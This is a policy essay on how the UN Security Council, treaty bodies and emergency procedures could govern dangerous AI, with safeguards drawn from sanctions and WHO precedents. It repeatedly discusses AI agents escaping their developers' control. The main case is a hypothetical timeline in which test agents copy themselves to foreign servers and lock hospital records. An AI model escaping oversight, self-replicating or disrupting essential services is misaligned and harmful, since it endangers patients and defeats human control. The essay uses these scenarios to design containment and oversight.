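The word "weapon" does not fit a general AI model. No private person has a good reason to own a nerve agent, so states can ban possession and arrest someone before he has hurt anybody. But the same AI model might help both a would-be poisoner and a student doing chemistry homework. Banning possession of such models would ban the industry, so the adapted text has to prohibit a use instead. Police would then need evidence of intent, which they usually get later than evidence of possession. States could still ban outright any system built or altered specifically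 to design pathogens or attack power grids, as the last part of paragraph 2 does.

Either advanced chips or model weights could replace "related materials". Chips are physical, expensive and made by few companies, so customs officers can check them much as they check a centrifuge. Weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model, are closer to the danger but harder to control. Officials can find missing nerve agent by checking an inventory, but someone who steals a copy of the weights leaves the original where it was. A customer can also use a model over the internet from another country without the weights crossing the border. Developers would therefore have to check who their customers are and what they will use the model for, much as a licensing officer asks an exporter about the users and uses of a product.

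Nicolini argues in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* that Resolution 1540 takes no account of intangible AI technologies with both civilian and military uses. This is slightly overstated, because the resolution's definition of related materials includes "technology" and governments already control exports of some software. The larger gap is that there is no multilateral list of dangerous AI models. The Security Council could rely on lists kept by others, as Resolution 1540 does, but only once those lists exist.

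Someone would also have to keep the criteria for regulating AI systems current. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. This threshold is easy to check, but it becomes less reliable as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing. Testing for particular abilities is more accurate but gives developers and governments more to dispute. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which exporting countries coordinate their controls on arms and sensitive technology, could in theory maintain a list of such criteria. But it works by consensus, and other members have accused Russia of blocking updates, according to *Governing dual-use technologies*.

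Openly released models fit the precedents worst. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot check who downloads them, see how people use the model or take it back, and users can strip out its safeguards. Almost every control in paragraph 3 therefore has to operate before publication. Copying existing export rules would not achieve this, because Wassenaar's controls exempt software that is already in the public domain. A stricter text could require a developer to test a listed model and get permission before releasing its weights.

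China would probably resist a permit requirement for publishing open models. In September its ambassador urged all countries to promote open-source AI, dpa-AFX reports, and Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open models. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face raised a more general objection before the Council, warning of the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else, according to Xinhua. A permit would be easiest to justify if it applied only to models that had failed a specific test, such as one for help with biological weapons.

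The adapted text also does little about loss of control. Paragraphs 1 and 2 assume that somebody intends harm, which is not the case in an accident. The testing and security duties in paragraph 3 could still be useful, but the law would then be regulating well-meaning developers, which is different from targeting terrorists and their helpers.

### Developers in states with a veto

Most frontier developers are headquartered in the United States or China. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American. DeepSeek and Moonshot are Chinese, and both were expected to brief the Council in September, according to *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026). France has Mistral, and Google's main AI laboratory is in London. The states that could do most about these companies can therefore veto any binding Council measure against them.

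The United States and China, the two most important host states, have taken different positions. The United States rejects any global regulator, while The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. China has not yet had to give anything up for this openness, because nobody expects the United States to let such a proposal through. It might be less open if inspectors were about to arrive at a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek.

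The Council could still act against a developer in a country without a veto, such as Canada or South Korea. That could be worth doing if the developer were reckless, but the Council would be holding minor companies to a rule it could not apply to the leading ones. Other states would have good reason to see this as protecting the leading companies' market share.

The permanent members might agree on a text that spared their own developers, as Resolution 1540 spared their arsenals. A resolution about terrorists' use of AI could bind every state while requiring little of OpenAI or DeepSeek. Even such a text would not be easy to negotiate. In September 2026, as the Council marked 25 years since the September 11 attacks, members prepared their first joint statement on terrorism in five years. The talks were reportedly tense, partly because of new language on technology (Global Issues, *Security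 Council LIVE*, 2026).

The veto does not apply to procedural decisions of the Security Council. In 1959 the Council sent a subcommittee to gather information on fighting in Laos despite a Soviet vote against it, because it treated the decision as procedural. Nine members might try to set up an AI committee in the same way. A permanent member would dispute that the decision was procedural, and the committee, if created, could only invite companies and governments to cooperate.

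Permanent members can also agree in advance to give up some of the veto's protection. When they negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, they arranged for the old UN sanctions to return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could then only help restore the sanctions, so Russia could not use one to shield Iran when Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure in 2025. A state hosting a frontier developer could accept a similar procedure for AI, under which a measure would take effect unless the Council voted to stop it. But Iran accepted the procedure in return for relief from sanctions, and nobody currently has anything comparable to offer the United States.

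### Routes outside the Security Council

States can set up a treaty agency without the Security Council's approval. The agency could have its own inspectors, technical staff and voting rules, and no state would have a veto unless the treaty gave it one. It would bind only the states that joined, so if the United States stayed out, the agency could not enter most of the data centres that matter. An agency modelled on the IAEA would also have to refer serious violations to the Security Council, where any permanent member could veto action.

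*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examined what earlier organisations gained and lost by putting one body in charge of a subject. A central body has more political weight and spares poorer countries the cost of attending many meetings, but it is slow to create. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts, while a later round with 125 parties took 91 months. AI developers release new models several times a year, so a treaty that took eleven years would need a way to update its technical rules without renegotiation.

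The same paper describes a trade-off between breadth and depth. Strict rules deter states from joining, so rules that all states can accept tend to require little. The Paris climate agreement imposed few legal duties so that the American president could join without Senate approval, and the United States later left anyway. Cihon and colleagues think that starting with a smaller group of important states might avoid this trade-off. For AI, the smallest useful group is the United States and China, because they hold most of the computing power. Cihon and colleagues also warn that a badly designed central body may be worse than none, because it can block better efforts. Their paper predates today's AI systems, but this argument does not depend on the technology.

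An emergency mechanism modelled on the WHO's would be faster to use. Governments would appoint a director who could declare an AI emergency after hearing experts, and who could then advise companies to shut down certain agents or hospitals to disconnect from a compromised service. Most network operators would want that advice. But the director could not compel anyone, and would depend on information that developers and governments chose to share. The mechanism would also need a founding treaty. The WHO could adopt its regulations quickly because states had given its Assembly that power in 1946, and no AI organisation has a similar constitution.

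The General Assembly includes every UN member. In August 2025, it created the UN's scientific panel on AI and a forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as the Stimson Center notes. Before Latvia's November presidency of the Security Council, its ambassador said the Council did not intend to create global rules for AI and that this task remained with the Assembly (Yeni Şafak, *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*). The Assembly can recommend standards, ask the panel for evidence and start treaty negotiations, but it cannot order a state to do anything.

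Under the Uniting for Peace resolution, the General Assembly can recommend collective measures when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Security Council from doing its job. *Arguments from Failure in International Law* (Hailbronner, 2025) traces the resolution to the United States' search for a way around Soviet vetoes during the Korean War. The Assembly adopted it by 52 votes to 5 in November 1950. Nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call an emergency session of the Assembly, and a veto cannot prevent it.

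In February 2022 the Council called such a session on Ukraine despite Russia's vote against it. The Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw its troops, but Russia did not. The vote may have made it easier for willing governments to justify sanctions. A vote on a dangerous AI system might similarly help governments that wanted to restrict the system in their own markets to justify doing so, but it would not stop a developer that had its own government's support.

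Hailbronner calls the reasoning behind Uniting for Peace an argument from failure, in which one institution claims another's task because the other has not done it. She thinks such arguments assume that institutions have a duty to cooperate with each other, which is rare between states but more plausible inside the UN. For AI, the United States could reply that the Security Council has not failed and that its members simply disagree about whether the world needs common rules. The argument would be much stronger if the Council did nothing after a serious accident.

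### Proposals and the nuclear analogy

Much of the published work on international AI institutions borrows from nuclear policy. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 studies that do so. They and the policy papers she cites propose very different things:

- Sam Altman and colleagues proposed an oversight body like the IAEA in 2023.
- Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) revived a plan of 1946 that would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under international control.
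- O'Keefe (2024) proposed "Chips for Peace", in which member states regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI and restrict exports of key inputs to states that stay out.
- Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) expect rival states to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

O'Keefe's proposal deals best with the veto, because members would act through their own export laws and would not need the Security Council to punish outsiders. It works only if members control something outsiders need. The United States and its allies now control much of the supply of advanced chips, so the plan could put pressure on China but hardly on the United States. The sabotage proposal needs no institution, but if a government misjudged how its rival would respond, sabotage would raise the risk of the accidental conflict that an AI agreement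 is supposed to prevent.

Several writers doubt that the nuclear comparison is useful. Sepasspour and others note that AI is a general technology used across the economy, whereas nuclear weapons have one narrow purpose. Stewart adds that AI is digital and hard to detect. Private companies also lead its development, and experts still disagree about the danger. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) recall that the American plan for international control failed in 1946 because the Soviet Union rejected it, as it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The later Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded, in their view, because by then each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. They see no such shared interest in AI yet.

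Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ, because it can show which policies would fail and make it possible to discuss ambitious ideas. That is a fair defence of the research, but the comparison is less helpful to someone designing an agency, because the differences determine what inspectors can find. It seems most useful for political questions, such as how to give leading states a reason to join, and least useful for questions about detection.

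Other proposals do not depend on a security threat. If Druzin and colleagues are right that international law already obliges states to regulate AI, that obligation applies whether or not the Security Council finds a threat to the peace. They also discuss the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, the first binding treaty on the risks of AI, which is based on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention does not specifically address human extinction, and its parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

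Rules based on human rights or product safety give governments less reason to claim exceptional powers, and national courts can often apply them. Such rules can also reach foreign developers. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that wants European customers has to follow European rules wherever it trained its model. But a developer can avoid market rules by staying out of the market, and these rules do not stop developers from training or using a dangerous system inside their own laboratories.

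## Legal and procedural safeguards

International bodies have usually added safeguards only after something went wrong. The Security Council created an Ombudsperson for its al-Qaida list after Yassin Kadi won in court, and the WHO began naming its emergency advisers after the dispute over swine flu. In E-International Relations, Kreuder-Sonnen argues that international organisations tend to act informally and in secret because they lack real emergency constitutions, meaning rules written in advance about who may use exceptional powers and how. No international body has emergency powers over AI yet, so governments could still write such rules before granting those powers.

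States could put the safeguards in a treaty, which would bind any agency it created, or in a Security Council resolution adopted before any incident. A resolution would be quicker, but the Council could depart from it later by adopting another. Most of the safeguards would work in either.

### Before action

To avoid another undefined term like "terrorism" in Resolution 1373, or a description reworded in mid-crisis as in swine flu, governments could agree in advance that an AI emergency exists only if three conditions hold:

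1. A particular AI system has escaped the control of those responsible for it, or someone is using it to cause harm.
2. As a result, people in at least two countries have died or lost an essential service, or are about to.
3. The developer and its government cannot stop the harm, or refuse to.

Any change to this definition would apply only to later incidents. Naming a particular system would stop governments from treating AI in general as the threat, and the last condition would leave ordinary accidents to national regulators. On the known facts, the 2026 attack on Hugging Face would not qualify, because nobody died or lost an essential service and OpenAI could stop its agents once it noticed them. A planned system would need a separate trigger, such as an agreed test showing that its predecessor can already copy itself to outside computers.

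A published standard of evidence would make it easier to reject false claims like those the Council heard about Iraq in 2003. For AI, the standard could rise with the burden an order imposes. A two-week order might need only a reasonable and credible basis, which is the Ombudsperson's test, while a longer one would need confirmation from two independent sources. Whoever presented the evidence would have to state whether each fact came from computer logs, witnesses or intelligence. Intelligence would not count unless the investigators had seen the original material.

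Those investigators should be independent of governments and companies, to avoid a repeat of the spying dispute over UNSCOM. An AI investigation could follow the stricter rules of UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC. The UN would employ the investigators, two teams would analyse the same logs separately, and the developer would keep a copy so it could dispute the results.

Even independent investigators can do little without access. In October 2026 IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the Council that his inspectors had been ready to return to Iran for months. Iran had not given them the access they needed to verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). The rules therefore have to cover refusals. Investigators could report separately what they had confirmed, disproved and been unable to check. A refusal might justify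 a short-term order, but it should not count as proof of a suspicion, the way UNSCOM's unresolved questions about Iraq did for some governments.

The last safeguard before action is to have one body declare the emergency and another choose the measures. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen trace the idea to Clinton Rossiter, an American political scientist who studied emergency government in the 1940s. They suggest that a committee of member states could declare an emergency, and the organisation's executive would then decide what to do. At the WHO the director-general does both, which gives her office a reason to declare emergencies.

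A new AI agency could adopt their model directly. The Security Council could not, because Article 39 gives it both tasks. But it could promise to use the emergency procedure only after an independent expert panel had certified that the three conditions were met. The Council would then decide whether and how to act.

This division would also match each body's strengths. Heath argues that expert organisations are badly suited to the political decisions a crisis requires, and often make choices that neither science nor politics can justify. Engineers can find out whether an escaped system is still running, but governments are better placed to decide whether stopping it is worth shutting down a hospital's booking system. One of Heath's remedies is "forced dissent", which an AI panel could apply by assigning one member to write the case against declaring an emergency and publishing that case with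 the decision.

### During action

The rules should include a complete list of permitted measures. For AI it could be short:

- making a developer keep its logs and show them to investigators
- disconnecting a named system from outside networks
- suspending a named test, training run or model
- cutting off the computing power for a named training run

Anything else, such as freezing a company's assets, would need an ordinary Council resolution. The list should also exclude general laws and new permanent bodies, so that one emergency could not produce lasting law, as happened in 2001. In the forum by Heupel and colleagues, the political theorist Markus Patberg explains that an emergency constitution can authorise narrow measures, such as a curfew. Using one as an open-ended mandate to build institutions, as governments did informally in the euro crisis, would defeat its purpose. The text should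 state that it does not authorise force. Chile asked for such a sentence in Resolution 1540, but the Council did not include one.

Each measure should also be necessary and proportionate. The rules could require the deciding body to record which milder measures it considered, why they would not be enough, and who else the measure would harm. An AI order should depend on the harm it could prevent, not on how many computers an AI agent had reached. The WHO's swine flu alert, by contrast, depended only on how far the virus had spread.

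Developers will worry that investigators might leak their models, and governments will worry that an inquiry might reveal security flaws to attackers. The rules could therefore require investigators to examine model weights on the developer's premises, on machines with no outside connection, and let them take away their results but not the weights. The rules could also forbid investigators to pass what they learn to an intelligence agency or use it for anything other than the inquiry. Investigators would tell the people who could repair a flaw before publishing anything about it. Secret evidence should still be open to scrutiny. As in the second Kadi case, a reviewer could read it even if the developer received only a summary.

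Human rights limits would protect people as well as companies, and the WHO's regulations are a partial model for them. A legal text on AI could rule out using an emergency to restrict lawful speech, detain people or monitor the public. It could also give hospitals and other essential services time to replace a system before anyone switched it off. Anyone named in an order would receive the reasons and a hearing, which Kadi did not get. If advance warning would let that person destroy evidence, the hearing could take place within a week after the order.

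### End dates and the veto

An end date keeps emergency powers from outlasting the emergency, but in the Security Council it also lets a single permanent member end a measure by vetoing its renewal. Without an end date, a measure lasts until the Council repeals it, so a single permanent member can keep it in force by vetoing the repeal, which lawyers call a reverse veto. Kreuder-Sonnen and Jonathan White observe that such veto points often make measures harder to reverse than to adopt.

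The UN sanctions on Iran show both effects. In July 2015 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2231, which endorsed the nuclear deal with Iran and prepared the way for lifting the sanctions (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015). Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could have vetoed a new resolution to do so.

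Paragraph 11 solved this by reversing the vote, as UN News (2025) explains. A party to the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote to continue the sanctions relief, and if it did not, the old sanctions returned. Britain, France or the United States could therefore restore the sanctions with a single veto.

Britain, France and Germany used this procedure, known as snapback, in August 2025. On 19 September, four Security Council members voted for a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft needed nine votes in favour, so it failed without a veto. A week later, a draft to extend the relief failed by the same count, according to the United Nations' *Security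 Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

The restored sanctions have no end date, and the Western permanent members can veto any repeal. But the panel of experts meant to monitor them had only a one-year mandate. In September 2026 eleven members voted to extend it, but Russia and China vetoed the extension (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). Britain maintains that the sanctions still bind every state but accepts that the panel will no longer operate (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*).

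The panel had never started work anyway. The UN Secretary-General proposed people to serve on it, but Council members did not approve them, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026). The sanctions committee also had no chair for the first nine months of 2026 because Council members could not agree on who should lead the Council's committees.

Russia and China also deny that the sanctions came back. Russia argued that the Western states had lost the right to restore them by breaking the deal themselves, and China blamed the American withdrawal of 2018, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. Both consider Resolution 2231 to have expired on 18 October 2025. Iran was still making that argument in December 2026, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec.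 Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*. Britain replies that a party only had to notify the Council of what it believed to be significant non-performance. Because that trigger is so subjective, the reverse veto decided the vote without resolving whether the vote was valid.

An AI order could avoid some of this by making its renewal depend on an independent finding.

| What the resolution provides | What one permanent member can do | Example |
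|---|---|---|
| The measure lasts until the Council repeals it | Keep it alive | The duties in Resolution 1540 |
| The measure lapses unless the Council renews it | End it | The panel on Iran |
| The measure returns unless the Council votes to keep it lifted | Bring it back | Resolution 2231 |
| The measure continues while an expert panel confirms the danger, up to a fixed limit | Nothing until the limit | None for sanctions, though the Ombudsperson's recommendations can take effect without a Council vote |

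Under the last rule, an order might run for 14 days and then continue for 30 days at a time, as long as the expert panel confirmed that the emergency still existed. It would end after six months unless the Council adopted a new resolution. The permanent members would have to agree in advance to give up some control over how long orders last. They accepted something similar in Resolution 2231, but only as part of a deal that gave each of them something it wanted.

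The expert panel's mandate should last as long as the measures it monitors. To prevent the kind of blockage that stopped the panel on Iran, the Secretary-General's nominees could take office automatically unless nine Council members objected within two weeks.

### After action

States and developers should be able to ask three independent reviewers to narrow or end an order, and the reviewers should answer within two weeks. People on the first UN al-Qaida sanctions list had no such remedy. The reviewers would need fixed terms and money set aside in advance, because a UN cash shortage has delayed the work of the Ombudsperson for that list. The General Assembly could elect them, so that officials don't choose who reviews their own decisions, as the WHO's director-general did after swine flu. The reviewers' ruling would stand unless the Security Council voted to overturn it, and any permanent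 member could protect the ruling by vetoing that attempt.

Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen distinguish this kind of legal review from political review, in which an assembly of states examines how an organisation used its powers. An AI agency should have both, because a legal reviewer can find that an order broke the rules, but only governments can decide that the rules were wrong. Outside criticism can also improve an organisation's own review. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen think pressure from the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly affected the work of the WHO's review committee.

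An AI panel should publish its members' names and interests when they are appointed, to avoid the secrecy that damaged the WHO over swine flu. It should publish its reasons for each decision within three days, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. Conflicts of interest will be hard to avoid because many leading AI researchers have worked for a developer, taken its money or owned its shares. Excluding all of them would leave too few experts. The panel could instead exclude current employees and shareholders, and keep other members off cases about a former employer or its close competitors, since a developer gains when a competitor has to pause.

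A developer mistakenly ordered to stop a training run still has to pay for its staff and rented computers. If the reviewers found that the order had no reasonable basis, a fund could repay these direct costs, but not the developer's expected profits. Countries with large AI industries could pay into the fund, and a government that had knowingly supplied false evidence would have to reimburse it.

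Compensation is harder to decide when an order was reasonable at the time but later proved unnecessary. Refusing it would discourage developers from reporting incidents, but covering all their losses might make governments afraid to act. One compromise would be to pay half the direct costs, and only to developers that reported the incident promptly and cooperated.

### A hypothetical incident

Suppose a Canadian developer is testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. Some of the agents reach the open internet, copy themselves to rented servers in six countries and lock patient records at hospitals in Poland, Kenya and Chile. In this scenario, governments have already agreed on the safeguards, and every country has the national laws it needs to carry out an order.

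| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Hospitals lose access to their records. Polish officials trace the attack to rented servers but do not know who is behind it. |
| 2 | The developer discovers that its agents have escaped, shuts down its own machines and informs the Canadian regulator. Canada warns other governments and the expert panel. |
| 3 | Panel members on duty meet by video. The developer hands over its logs, and two teams begin to analyse them separately. |
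| 4 | Both teams find copies still running on about forty servers abroad. The panel certifies an emergency and publishes one member's argument that criminals may have stolen the agents. |
| 5 | The Security Council hears Canada, the affected states and the developer. For 14 days, it orders states to have the servers disconnected and the developer's agent tests stopped. It rejects a ban on all the developer's training, because nothing connects the rest of it to the attack. |
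| 6 | Most hosting companies disconnect the servers. A clinic that uses one of them gets two days to move its appointment system. |
| 8 | The Council publishes its reasons. |
| 10 | The developer asks for a review because the order also stops tests of an unrelated customer-service agent. |
| 17 | The reviewers agree and exempt that agent. |
| 19 | The panel finds copies on three remaining servers, so the order to disconnect continues. The order to stop the tests lapses, because the developer has repaired the fault. |
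| 31 | The last copy is gone. The panel confirms this and the remaining order ends. |
| 90 | The panel publishes its full report. The developer claims its direct costs for the twelve days when the order wrongly stopped the customer-service tests. |

The international procedure would do little to help the hospitals in the first four days, when their own technicians, the developer and national authorities would have to limit the damage. The Council's order would matter mainly for servers in countries that had been slow to act.

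If the developer were American or Chinese, its government could withhold the logs on day 3 or veto the order on day 5. The panel could still publish what the affected countries had found, and each government could disconnect servers on its own territory. But nobody outside the host country could make the developer stop its tests.

### Objections

Five days is fast for diplomacy, but an attack can finish sooner, as the one on Hugging Face did in about three days. The rules could therefore let the panel's on-duty members order a 72-hour disconnection before the Council meets and without a full investigation. They would not be allowed to repeat the order on the same facts. Limited review would be reasonable here because a server is easy to reconnect. Longer-lasting measures should get more review beforehand, since a company may not recover from a year's closure. If the danger came from a planned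 system, a few weeks of hearings would usually do little harm, provided the developer could not start training in the meantime.

Removing the safeguards would not make the Council much faster, because most of its delays come from politics. Resolution 1373 took seventeen days although every member supported it, and the Council's first resolution on Covid-19 took months. The objection about speed still holds for an attack that does irreversible damage within hours. No international body could stop such an attack in time, with or without safeguards, so developers and network operators would need their own ways to shut systems down.

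The Council might also ignore its own rules. Patberg doubts that courts would enforce an emergency constitution during a crisis. Many courts refused to restrain governments during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the EU's Court of Justice largely deferred to the European Central Bank's expertise when it reviewed one of the bank's programmes for buying government debt. Kreuder-Sonnen and White are more hopeful, pointing to Germany's largely lawful response to the pandemic. They argue that good emergency rules would have to make judicial review effective.

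However, Germany's government answers to a parliament and a constitutional court, while no comparable body oversees the Security Council. Even in the European courts, Kadi waited nearly seven years for his first victory. The objection therefore holds for a Council resolution. It is weaker for a treaty agency, because member states could give a court power over the agency from the start.

Safeguards could make emergency powers easier to use by making them look normal. Monika Heupel describes how this happened with Resolution 1540. The committee that oversees it worked with respected organisations and copied reporting methods that states already knew. It also gave possible critics reasons to cooperate, and the Council did not punish states that deliberately failed to comply. Expert panels and review procedures might likewise make an AI emergency seem routine. But Heupel notes that by 2021,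 apart from follow-up resolutions, the Council had adopted only one more general law of this kind, on foreign terrorist fighters in 2014. The risk is manageable, especially if the panel publishes the cases in which it refuses to declare an emergency.

The objection that powerful states would escape oversight is the hardest to answer. The American ambassador told the General Assembly that Russia had sent fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles to Iran in late 2025, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). If he is right, Russia vetoed a panel that might have investigated Russia itself. Russia says that it vetoed the panel because the sanctions had no legal basis.

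A permanent member cannot veto the Council's agenda, so the Council was able to vote twice in 2026 to hold a meeting on Iran despite Russian and Chinese opposition. Russia also had to defend its veto publicly before the General Assembly. The United States now plans a monitoring panel outside the Council, though a panel of Iran's opponents will find it harder to convince others that its reports are impartial. Similar steps could make an AI incident public but would not force the host government to act.

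Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen add that powerful states and companies can easily capture vague emergency powers, so limits on an organisation also limit those who would misuse it. A fair hearing would be much more useful to a small country whose developer faced an order than to the United States or China, which could veto the order. Without safeguards, the permanent members could protect their own developers just as easily, and everyone else would be easier to mistreat.
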